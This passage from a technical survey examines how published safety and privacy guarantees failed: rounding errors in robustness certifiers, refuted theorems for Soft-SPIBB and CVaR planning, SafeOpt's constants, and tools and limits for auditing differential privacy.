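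Jia and Rinard suggest removing the differences between machines by restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, every machine can round its result to the same exact value, so a proof about that value would hold on all of them. However, researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

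### When the errors are large enough to matter

Rounding errors are mostly too small to matter for naturally trained networks running in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. To make a certificate false, the rounding error must exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus any safety margin built into the check. Most certified images pass easily. Voráček and Hein compared the standard and repaired smoothing methods on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the shares of images the two methods certified never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Murray tested a formally verified certifier and found false certificates for naturally trained networks only at radii of about two millionths or less.

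An attacker also gains little from a radius that is slightly too large. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the altered image was at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. The formula gives the exact distance at which a linear classifier's answer changes, so an attacker who went very slightly beyond the radius could change the answer without exploiting rounding.

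The objection fails when the person who built the network has a reason to cheat. Zombori and colleagues, Szász and colleagues, and Voráček and Hein all used weights or classifiers designed to turn a tiny rounding error into a completely different answer. Their results are weak evidence of how often networks built in good faith receive false certificates, but they matter to a regulator or customer who uses a verifier to decide whether to trust someone else's network.

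Low precision can also make rounding errors a problem for networks that weren't designed to exploit them. Voráček and Hein put typical rounding errors at around 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used robustness certificates, so the practical risk was still hypothetical.

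## Safe reinforcement learning theorems that did not hold

Two guarantees in safe reinforcement learning were false even in exact arithmetic, because their proofs relied on properties that many decision problems lack. One was about learning a policy from recorded data, and the other was about planning to avoid the worst outcomes. The theorem for another method, SafeOpt, is correct, but researchers usually run SafeOpt with constants that the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment with such a constant, SafeOpt broke its safety limit in 29% of runs.

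### Small changes where data is scarce

SPIBB, the algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, learns from a fixed record and copies the baseline policy wherever the record has too few visits to a state-action pair. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, considered this all-or-nothing rule too cautious. Their Soft-SPIBB algorithms can change the policy anywhere, but only slightly where data is scarce. In every state x, the new policy π and the baseline π_b must satisfy

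Σ e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε, summed over the actions a.

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x, and ε is a budget for change, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The error function e(x, a) measures how uncertain the learner is about an action. If the record contains N visits to the pair, one version is

e_Q(x, a) = √((2/N) · ln(2 · |X| · |A|/δ)),

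where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

With 25 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, this error is about 0.13 for an action with 1,000 visits and 1.3 for one with ten. If ε = 0.1, the algorithm can move up to 38% of the probability between two actions with 1,000 visits each, but only 7% from one of them to an action with ten visits.

The algorithms first estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the record. They then repeatedly calculate the long-run value of each action under the current policy and shift probability toward the better actions within the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues called the method provably safe and gave two theorems to support this.

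Their Theorem 1 needs an extra condition. In every state, the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline on average when both are scored with the baseline's estimated action values. The new policy's expected total reward is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, lower than the baseline's by at most

ε · V_max/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, and V_max is the largest possible expected total reward. Soft-SPIBB meets the condition in its first round, which uses the baseline's action values. Later rounds use the values of the most recent policy, so the final policy may not meet it.

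Theorem 2 drops the condition and relies on an assumption about the data instead. With e_P, a similar error function for the transition probabilities, Assumption 1 requires a constant κ below 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

average of e_P at the next pair ≤ κ · e_P at the current pair.

In other words, uncertainty must not grow much from one step to the next.

### Why the assumption fails

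Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, refuted the assumption with an MDP in which the only action in the starting state leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the data contain N visits to the start, each end state has about N/n visits. The error function is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the average uncertainty grows by a factor of at least √n from the start to the end states.

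The assumption therefore fails with n end states whenever √n is greater than 1/γ, so two end states are enough for any γ above about 0.71. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows uncertainty to grow by a factor of at most 1.05. If the record has 100 visits to the start and 50 to each end state, uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.41. An uneven split increases the factor further, to 2.11 with 90 visits to one end state and ten to the other. More data does not help, because the visits are still divided among the end states.

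This MDP is artificial, but the same problem arises wherever one action leads to several states that are hard to reach in any other way. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the randomly generated MDPs from Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, which used a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption.

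Theorem 2 would have been of little practical use even where its assumption held. One term of its bound is

(1 + γ)/((1 − γ)² · (1 − κγ)) · ε · V_max.

With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, this is 15,600 times ε · V_max, compared with 20 times in Theorem 1.

The counterexample removes the support for the safety claim, but it does not show Soft-SPIBB producing a bad policy. Theorem 2 depends on Assumption 1, which fails in ordinary problems. Scholl and colleagues cite a 2020 paper and a doctoral thesis that repeated the claim of provable safety. A proof checker could have accepted Theorem 2 as written. It would have exposed the problem only if someone had tried to prove the algorithm safe on every MDP, which would have required proving Assumption 1.

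### A gap in the other theorem

Scholl and colleagues also found a gap in the proof of Theorem 1. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the baseline's estimated action values. This inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to be from its expected value. But the action values in Soft-SPIBB come from solving equations that involve the whole estimated model, so they are not averages of this kind. Scholl and colleagues did not know how to apply the inequality to them.

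Their corrected theorem estimates an action's value by averaging the total rewards, or returns, that followed each visit to it in the record. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this average if the returns are independent. The new policy must then do at least as well as the baseline when both are scored with these averages. The rest of the proof is short:

- The difference in performance is a sum over states. Each state contributes the baseline's true action values times the changes in the action probabilities, weighted by how often the new policy visits the state.
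- Each true action value is the estimate plus an error. The estimates contribute nothing negative, because the new policy scores at least as well on them.
- The errors contribute at most ε · G_max per visit, because of the budget for change. G_max is the largest possible return.
- With discounting, the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ).

The loss is therefore at most ε · G_max/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. G_max replaces V_max because a single run can have a larger return than any expected value.

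Nadjahi and colleagues pointed out that a version of Soft-SPIBB with only one round of improvement meets the conditions of Theorem 1. The corrected theorem doesn't cover that version either, because it uses action values from the estimated model. Nobody has shown that the guarantee for this version is false, but the published proof does not establish it. A proof checker would have exposed this gap, because it would not have accepted the use of Hoeffding's inequality without a proof of independence.

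The corrected theorem also has a weak point, because the returns that follow two nearby visits in one long recording include many of the same rewards and so are not strictly independent.

### The repaired algorithm and how much data it needs

Scholl and colleagues added the missing condition to the faster of the two Soft-SPIBB algorithms to produce Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. They also proposed Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has no safety proof and counts a change against the budget only if it makes an uncertain action more likely.

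They compared these with older algorithms on the random MDPs and on the toy problem of the boat near a waterfall. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times and recorded its average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which is unproven, did best in the SPIBB family on both measures. Despite its faulty proof, the original Soft-SPIBB did slightly better than its repaired version, while SPIBB, which has a valid guarantee, was among the worst.

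These results are not evidence for or against the guarantees, because Scholl and colleagues had tuned the settings for performance. They used δ = 1, which only requires a guarantee to hold with probability at least 0. On the waterfall problem they also used ε = 1, which would allow a loss of 800 points, although no return can exceed 80.

A second experiment used settings that made the guarantees meaningful. With ε = 0.01, the repaired algorithm can score at most 8 points below the baseline's 29.5, so its guaranteed minimum is 21.5. This is still a weak guarantee, since choosing actions at random scores 20.7 and the best possible policy scores 43.1.

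The table gives the average score over the worst 1% of runs. The second version of the repaired algorithm uses an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that depends on how much the observed returns vary. DUIPI is an older method that estimates the variance of the action values.

| Recorded steps | Repaired algorithm, Hoeffding | Repaired algorithm, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
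| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With 5,000 steps, the repaired algorithm hardly improved on the baseline. The Hoeffding version gained only 2.6 points even with a million steps on a problem with 25 states. The gains were small because, at δ = 0.01, the budget would allow a complete switch from one action to another only after about 810,000 recorded visits to each.

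DUIPI did much better with large amounts of data, but its stated minimum is not a strict guarantee because it assumes that action values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them. All stated minimums held in every run, which suggests they may be lower than necessary.

### Planning for the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 1% of runs. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0. Bank regulators use CVaR, and researchers have applied it to problems such as self-driving cars and HIV treatment.

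CVaR is also the lowest average reward that an imaginary adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary can multiply each probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 0.5, the adversary doubles the probability of the worst half of the outcomes and removes the rest.

Finding the policy with the highest CVaR is hard. Planning algorithms usually work backward from the last decision, which is possible because a plan's average reward is the weighted average of its rewards from each state it can reach. CVaR doesn't combine this way, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst fraction depends on the possible outcomes in other states.

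Pflug and Pichler found a step-by-step decomposition for a fixed policy. Suppose the process moves to state s with probability p_s. Then

CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · (CVaR at level αζ_s/p_s of the reward from s),

where ζ_s is the probability that the adversary gives to state s, at most p_s/α. An adversary who makes a state more likely has less power left once the process gets there, so the risk level in that state rises toward 1.

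*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this from evaluating a policy to finding the best one. Its algorithm treats the current risk level as part of the state and works backward, picking the best action for each combination of state and risk level. (The paper minimizes costs, which is equivalent.) Since the risk level can be any number between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses a grid of levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues proved bounds on the resulting error. They described the algorithm as the first to compute globally optimal policies for nontrivial problems of this kind, and wrote that it finds the optimal policies for all risk levels at once.

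### The order of maximum and minimum

The algorithm is optimal only if the planner and the adversary can swap turns without changing the result. To find the best CVaR, the planner has to commit to a policy before the adversary reweights the outcomes:

max over policies of (min over ζ of the weighted sum).

The algorithm reverses the order. At each state, it picks the best action for whatever risk level the adversary has chosen:

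min over ζ of (max over policies of the weighted sum).

Whoever chooses second has the advantage, so the second value is never lower than the first. The two values are equal if there is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Chow and colleagues assumed that a saddle point exists.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that such decompositions may fail. Their counterexample has two equally likely states and one decision, with α = 0.5. In state 1, the planner can take a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or a safe action that pays 0. State 2 always pays 10.

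The gamble's true CVaR is −14, the average of the worst half of its outcomes, which consists of −50 (probability 0.2) and part of the 10s (probability 0.3). The safe action's CVaR is 0 because its worst half is all 0. Mixing the two actions at random doesn't help, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

The next table shows the weighted sum for several choices by the adversary.

| Adversary's weight on state 1 | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
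|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all weights | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A planner who commits first gets 0, the better of −14 and 0. The algorithm takes the lowest value in the last column and reports 4, which no policy can achieve.

The difference arises because the adversary can keep the safe action's value at 0 only by putting all the weight on state 1. The risk level there is then 1, so the gamble is worth its ordinary average of 40. In the algorithm's calculation, the planner would switch to the gamble, so the adversary chooses a weight of 0.6 instead. In reality, there is no adversary to respond to, and the planner must commit to one action. The two actions are tied at a weight of 0.6, so the algorithm could even choose the gamble, which has a true CVaR of −14.

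A finer grid of risk levels doesn't solve this problem, since the error is in the exact formula. According to Hau and colleagues, the result contradicts two of the theorems in the 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues and refutes claims or conjectures of optimality in at least five later papers. It also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that others missed the error because the decomposition works for a fixed policy.

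A single counterexample refutes a claim of optimality, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm goes wrong or by how much. Machine-checking the proof would have caught the error, because the checker would have rejected the swap without a proof that a saddle point exists.

Hau and colleagues found a worse failure in a 2022 method by Ni and Lai for a related measure, entropic value at risk. The method's decomposition can overestimate this measure even when the policy is fixed and only one action is available. Hau and colleagues proved a corrected formula for evaluating a fixed policy, but it also fails when used to search for the best policy.

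### Why value at risk is different

The same idea works for value at risk (VaR), the highest reward threshold that the outcome falls below with probability at most α. In its decomposition, a planner divides an allowance for failure among the states, rather than an adversary reweighting them. The VaR is the best result over all ways of dividing the allowance, so the planner chooses both the policy and the division to maximize the result, and the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter.

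In the gamble example, suppose that α = 0.3. The planner can allow the gamble in state 1 to fail 40% of the time, which uses 0.2 of the allowance. A threshold of 10 is then within the allowance, because state 2 always pays 10 and the gamble pays 100 when it succeeds. With the safe action, the outcome would be below 10 half the time, which exceeds the allowance. The method therefore picks the gamble and correctly reports a VaR of 10.

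Li and colleagues had published a similar method in 2022, but Hau and colleagues corrected some technical details. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, any number from 0 to 1 is a valid median. At α = 0.5, VaR takes the upper end, while Li and colleagues' objective takes the lower end. The correct decomposition for the lower end needs a strict inequality where Li and colleagues had a weak one.

Some CVaR methods are correct. They track the reward accumulated so far instead of the risk level, and the saddle-point problem doesn't affect them. Researchers had considered them less practical because the accumulated reward has no natural limits, whereas a risk level is always between 0 and 1.

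### When a policy looks safer than it is

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to how the algorithm evaluates policies. They proved that the decomposed value is never below a policy's true CVaR but can be above it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

The original decomposition can be inexact only when the policy's actions depend on the risk level, as they do in the algorithm by Chow and colleagues. In the example by Hau and colleagues, one fixed policy gambles in state 1 if the risk level is above 0.6 and otherwise plays safe. Its decomposed value is 4, reached when the adversary puts a weight of 0.6 on state 1. At that level the policy plays safe, so its true CVaR is 0. The decomposed value is too high because it includes a gamble that the policy never takes: the adversary could bring the value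 down to 0 only by raising the risk level to 1, where the policy would gamble.

Godbout and Durand describe this as a conflict between two constraints. The risk level in each state must be the one the true worst case requires, and the policy must choose the same actions at those levels as it does in practice. The decomposed value is correct exactly when both constraints can be met at once.

Godbout and Durand also refuted the claim that a single policy based only on the state and the current risk level can be optimal for all risk levels. In a similar example with three actions, starting at a risk level of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 leads to the same state with the same current risk level of 0.5. Each starting level requires a different action there, but such a policy must act the same way in all three cases. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level.

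It is still unclear how common these gaps are. The test that Godbout and Durand propose requires knowing the true worst case, which the decomposition was supposed to make easy to find. Their proofs cover only deterministic policies.

### SafeOpt and its constants

SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, is designed to find a system's best settings by trying them out, without ever trying a dangerous one. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. An unknown function f gives the performance of each setting, and a setting x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The user supplies a few settings known to be safe.

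After each trial, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function's value at every setting, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). It assumes that the true value lies between

μ(x) − β · σ(x) and μ(x) + β · σ(x).

If ℓ(x) is the lower end of this range and L is a Lipschitz constant for f, another setting x′ counts as safe when

ℓ(x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

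The algorithm is safe only if the ranges really contain f, so everything depends on β. In the version of the theorem that researchers use most often,

β = ‖f‖ + R · √(2(g + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the size of the measurement noise and g is the most information that the trials so far could have provided. The norm ‖f‖ measures how strongly the function varies compared with what the model expects.

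Programmers usually replace this formula with a fixed number. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) listed published work that used β = 2, 3 or 4, and knew of no implementation that used a value the theorem supports. One reason is that the theoretical value is often too large for the algorithm to find any new safe settings to try.

The first test used β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the theorem requires a β above 10. It checked whether the ranges contained the whole function in each of 10,000 datasets generated per function. On average, the ranges missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, though this number varied widely between functions (standard deviation 3,882).

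They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with an allowed failure rate of 1% where β came from a formula.

| How β was set | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Valid formula, wrong norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The valid formula is a sharper version of the one in the theorem, and a program can compute it from the data. Fiedler and colleagues use the name Real-β-SafeOpt for SafeOpt with this formula.

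These figures come from one artificial function, so they don't predict how often a real robot would crash. Several teams have reported success with fixed values of β, but finding a good value by trial and error may require unsafe trials, which SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

Unlike the guarantees for Soft-SPIBB and the CVaR algorithm, SafeOpt's theorem is true. The mistake is to apply it to a program that doesn't meet its conditions, much as some authors used the textbook formula for Gaussian noise at values of ε where it doesn't hold. A machine-checked proof of the theorem would not have prevented this, whereas a proof about the program would have failed because the program keeps β fixed.

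### Replacing the norm with a slope

The correct formula still requires the norm of an unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. A high guess makes the ranges so wide that the algorithm gets stuck, and users cannot tell what counts as high. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

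Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, which decides what is safe without using the statistical model. It needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring a value y at setting x, it accepts another setting x′ as safe if

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the measurement at x is 3, the noise is at most E = 0.5 and the function changes by at most L = 5 per unit of distance. The true value at x is then at least 2.5, so every setting within a distance of 0.5 is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, not just high probability. The model and β only influence which safe setting to try next, so users can adjust β without affecting safety.

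LoSBO has not been proven to find the best safe setting, although Fiedler and colleagues report that it did better than existing methods on several types of function. It also requires an upper limit on the noise, which normally distributed noise doesn't have.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is fair if the user has only data. Fiedler and colleagues had already warned against estimating the constant during the search, since the measurements would already have to be safe. They argue for LoSBO on the grounds that engineers often know how quickly a system can respond to a change in settings, whereas the norm has no such practical meaning. The original version of SafeOpt needs both the norm and a Lipschitz constant, so LoSBO at least removes one of the two unknowns.

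Other researchers keep the norm but estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because too high a norm makes the search overcautious and too low a norm can make it unsafe. "Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces" deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

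## How the errors were found

People who had not written the original paper or program ("others") found most of the errors in the table below while rechecking a proof, testing a program or building a competing tool. The time from claim to refutation ranged from a few weeks to about 13 years.

| Guarantee | Claimed | Refuted | How | Found by | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise in PINQ | 2009 | 2012 | analysis of floating-point noise | others | Mironov proposed the snapping mechanism |
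| Floating-point sums in privacy libraries | from 2009 | 2022 | writing proofs for library code | OpenDP's own team | maintainers worked on fixes |
| Sparse vector technique, Roth's notes | 2011 | 2016 | checking the proof | others | Lyu and colleagues published a correct version |
| Sparse vector technique, three applications | 2014–2015 | 2015 | checking the proofs | two authors of one application | same |
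| Optimal planning for CVaR | 2015 | 2023 | checking the proof | others | no repair of the decomposition |
| DPText | 2019 | 2022 | suspicious results, then checking the formula | others | no correction reported |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2019 | 2022 | checking the proof | others | corrected theorem and algorithm |
| Randomized smoothing on real computers | 2019 | 2022 | constructed counterexample | others | new sampling method |
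| Average pooling bounds in auto_LiRPA | 2020 or later | 2024 | planted counterexamples | team including α,β-CROWN developers | fixed |
| ADePT | 2021 | 2021 | checking the proof | others | no reply from the authors |
| GloRo | 2021 | 2025 | building a verified certifier | others | reported to the developers |
| DP-SGD with shuffling | 2021–2022 | 2024 | calculation, then audit | others, then a team with two authors of an affected paper | better sampling and accounting |
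| Backpropagation clipping | 2022 | 2022 | audit | others | authors began to add more noise |
| "Privacy for Free" | 2022 | 2022 | checking the proof, repeating experiments | others | original abstract still online |
| NNV's proofs on CIFAR-100 | 2025 | 2025 | comparing tools | competition organizers | penalty under one of two scorings |

The table covers only errors that someone noticed and published, so it is no guide to how many remain.

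Checking a proof usually shows exactly which step fails, but it can't reveal a bug in the code. An audit can catch either kind of error because it tests only what the program does, but it doesn't show the cause. After their audit of backpropagation clipping, Tramèr and colleagues still had to read the code to find the misplaced batch size. Comparing tools takes little effort, but it reveals an error only when they disagree, and someone still has to determine which one is wrong.

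### Automated searches for privacy violations

Refuting a claim of ε-differential privacy requires finding two neighboring datasets and a set of outputs that is more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on the other. Researchers have built several tools to automate this search.

*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) described the first of these tools, StatDP. It represents the two datasets by short lists of query answers. For example, it compares the answers 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 with 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, where every answer rises, or with 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, where some fall and others rise. The seven patterns have five or ten answers each, so that a developer can trace a counterexample through the code by hand.

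Some algorithms need further inputs, such as the threshold in the sparse vector technique. StatDP analyzes the source code to choose values that keep the noise low and send the runs on the two datasets down different branches. For example, if the answers are 1 on one dataset and 2 on the other, it picks a threshold between 1 and 2.

The tool then runs the algorithm 100,000 times on each list and tries many sets of outputs, such as "exactly nine answers are below the threshold" or "the average lies between two given numbers". It keeps the combination with the strongest evidence of a violation and tests it on 500,000 new runs per list to avoid bias.

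Suppose the chosen output occurs 30,000 times on the first list and 10,000 times on the second. To test a claim of ε = 0.7, StatDP keeps each of the 30,000 occurrences with probability e^−0.7, which leaves about 14,900. If the claim were true, this number should not exceed 10,000 by more than chance allows. It does, so StatDP rejects the claim. At ε = 1.1, about 9,990 occurrences remain, and StatDP can't reject the claim.

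StatDP rejected all four faulty versions of the sparse vector technique, and each test took less than 23 seconds. With one positive answer allowed, its estimates for Lee and Clifton's version were close to the truth:

| Claimed ε | Actual ε | Refuted up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.225 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.625 | 2.3 |

StatDP did less well on the version by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, which is not differentially private for any finite ε. When the claimed ε was 0.2, StatDP could only rule out values up to 0.5, probably because the leak grows with the number of queries and StatDP tried at most ten.

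Ding and colleagues deliberately tested StatDP on known errors and typical beginners' mistakes. One mistake was adding noise of scale ε instead of 1/ε to a histogram. At a claimed ε of 0.2, the true ε is 5, and StatDP rejected the program. At a claimed ε of 1.5, the true ε is about 0.67, so the program is more private than claimed, and a developer who tested only that setting would have missed the bug.

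*DP-Finder* (Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed patterns with numerical optimization. The tool starts with two inputs and a set of outputs, estimates the privacy loss by sampling, and adjusts the inputs and the output set to increase that loss. The optimizer needs a slope to follow, but an if-statement makes a program's output jump from one value to another, so DP-Finder rewrites the program as a smooth approximation. This requires access to the source code. The tool produces a lower bound on the true ε, which can show that a claimed ε is too low or that a proven upper bound is close to the true value.

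*DP-Sniper* (Bichsel, Steffen and colleagues, 2021) needs only the program's outputs. For a given pair of inputs, it trains a classifier, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, to guess which input produced an output. It then tests the set of outputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to one input, so nobody has to list candidate sets in advance. *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021) objects that the choice of classifier builds in assumptions about the outputs, which limits what one can prove about the method's performance.

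**Delta-Siege.** Earlier tools for (ε, δ)-differential privacy fixed either ε or δ and searched for a violation of the other. *Group and Attack* (2023) points out that many pairs of ε and δ lead to the same program. For example, with the textbook formula for Gaussian noise and a sensitivity of 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 give a standard deviation of about 9.7, and so do ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.00068. The program has to satisfy both guarantees, so a violation of either one exposes an error. The paper's tool, Delta-Siege, therefore searches a whole group of pairs at once. It found vulnerabilities in most of the frameworks tested, including several previously unknown ones, and did better than existing tools in 84% of cases. Its results can also help locate the cause of a violation.

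*General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) presents a method that estimates the whole tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections, rather than single pairs of ε and δ, without prior knowledge of the algorithm.

### What testing cannot do

When StatDP finds no violation, the program may be private, or the tool may not have tried the inputs that reveal a violation. Rare violations are especially easy to miss. Ding and colleagues describe a program that outputs 1 with probability e^−9, or about 1 in 8,100, on one input and otherwise always outputs 0. It violates differential privacy for every finite ε because an output of 1 reveals the input.

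Ding and colleagues write that detecting this would take billions of runs. That estimate seems far too high, because in 500,000 runs the output 1 should appear about 62 times on that input and never on the other. But StatDP would still miss it, because the tool ignores any output that occurs fewer than 100 times in its first 100,000 runs, and this one would occur about 12 times.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that such limits apply to any test that can only run the program. Their tester may run an unknown program on any dataset. With probability at least 2/3, it must accept the program if it is private and reject it if it misses the claimed guarantee by more than a margin α. If δ = 0 and the tester knows nothing about how the program works, no finite number of runs is enough.

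The proof uses programs that almost always output "no". Suppose two programs each output "yes" on dataset D with probability e^−21, or about one in 1.3 billion. On the neighboring dataset D′, the probability is e^−20, or about one in 485 million, for a private program with ε = 1, but e^−40 for a faulty program with ε = 19. The programs differ only in this second probability, and the number of runs needed to tell them apart grows without limit as "yes" becomes rarer.

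When δ is above 0, the guarantee allows for sufficiently rare events, and a finite number of runs is enough to test it. But the tester needs at least about 1/α² runs per dataset, which is 10¹⁶ runs if α is as small as a typical δ of 10⁻⁸. The number of runs also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs.

Gilbert and McMillan also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If r runs per dataset are enough to verify a guarantee, then for every program that misses the guarantee by more than α, an attacker can tell some pair of neighboring datasets apart from r outputs. The attacker generates r more outputs from one of the two datasets and gives both batches to the privacy tester, which should accept if the batches come from the same dataset and reject otherwise. A guarantee that can be verified with few runs must therefore be weak.

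A description of the program helps, even if the tester doesn't trust it. When every possible output has probability at least β, testing for δ = 0 takes on the order of ln(n)/(α²β²) runs per dataset, where n is the number of possible outputs. For 100 outputs with β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, that is about 460 million runs, ignoring constant factors.

The theorems in this work bound the number of runs rather than the computing time, and they concern a tester who has to be right about every possible program. Cebere and colleagues cite the work less precisely, as showing that auditing unrestricted algorithms is computationally intractable. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the impossibility result for δ = 0 to procedures that only try to disprove privacy. But an audit can still disprove the privacy claim of a particular program that leaks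 often enough, as one did for backpropagation clipping.

To make testing more effective, *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends separating the code that adds noise from the slower code that handles the data, because a test may need millions of runs. Tiny datasets are usually enough, such as an empty one and one with a single record. Testing two stages of a program together is less likely to expose a bug in only the first stage than testing that stage alone.

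Gaps in theory also make audits harder to interpret, because an ε measured well below the proven bound could mean either a weak attack or a loose bound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End* (2025), a survey of privacy auditing, names the lack of tight bounds for sampling methods such as shuffling as a major obstacle to tighter audits.

### What helped and what got in the way

Researchers found some of the errors by looking into results that seemed too good, such as DPText's high accuracy at low ε. Tramèr and colleagues chose to audit backpropagation clipping partly because, by their count, it outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30.

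They also chose it because its code was public and easy to run. The models were small enough for the team to train more than 250,000 of them. The original paper and the refutation both appeared in February 2022. Habernal had no public code to check for DPText.

Companies have differed in how much they reveal about their private data collection. Gilbert and McMillan noted in 2018 that Google had published a full description of its system, RAPPOR, while Apple's white paper and patent left many questions about its exact implementation unanswered.

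Not knowing the right answers was the main obstacle to finding errors in neural network verifiers, and it made Marabou's false 100% score in 2023 hard to challenge. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples to solve this problem.

A second implementation can expose a bug, but only if it is independent. Comparing Private-PGM's implementation of the JAM algorithm with the original research code exposed a wrong sensitivity. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the average pooling bug, but comparing their answers with Marabou's might have revealed it, because Marabou found counterexamples for some of the average pooling problems.

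### Known problems left unfixed

Errors were not always fixed after they were found. Opacus still leaked the size of the dataset in 2026, about four years after Cebere reported a similar problem. In 2020, Tramèr reported to TensorFlow Privacy an incorrect comparison between DP-SGD and another method of privacy analysis, and the report was still open in early 2022.

Mironov's 2012 warnings about gap-free noise and rounded sums went unheeded for even longer. Nearly ten years later, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP were using gap-free noise, and several major libraries still set the noise for sums without accounting for rounding.

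## What machine-checked proofs caught, and what they missed

The clearest test so far of what a machine-checked proof can prevent is the replacement for GloRo, the robustness certifier with two bugs in its code. Tobler and colleagues wrote the replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and proved it sound. In 2026 Murray, who had helped write it, found false certificates that it had issued. Nobody has found a mistake in the proof, but it covers networks that run in real arithmetic, and deployed networks run in floating point.

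### A certifier with a proof for its code

The verified certifier first calculates, once per network, an upper bound on how fast the margin between each pair of classes can change. Then, for each input, it takes the network's scores and a radius r, and either certifies the answer or leaves it uncertified.

In Dafny, a programmer writes a specification for each part of a program, and Dafny accepts the code only if it can prove that the code meets the specification. The one for the second stage covers every network N that has the calculated bounds and every input x for which N produces the given scores. If the program certifies the answer, then

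N assigns every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r to the same class as x.

A program that certified no inputs would also meet this specification, so Tobler and colleagues had to test separately whether their certifier was useful. At radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for GloRo on the same network. Attacks on the network showed that at most about 97.5% of the images could be robust, so the certifier missed few robust images.

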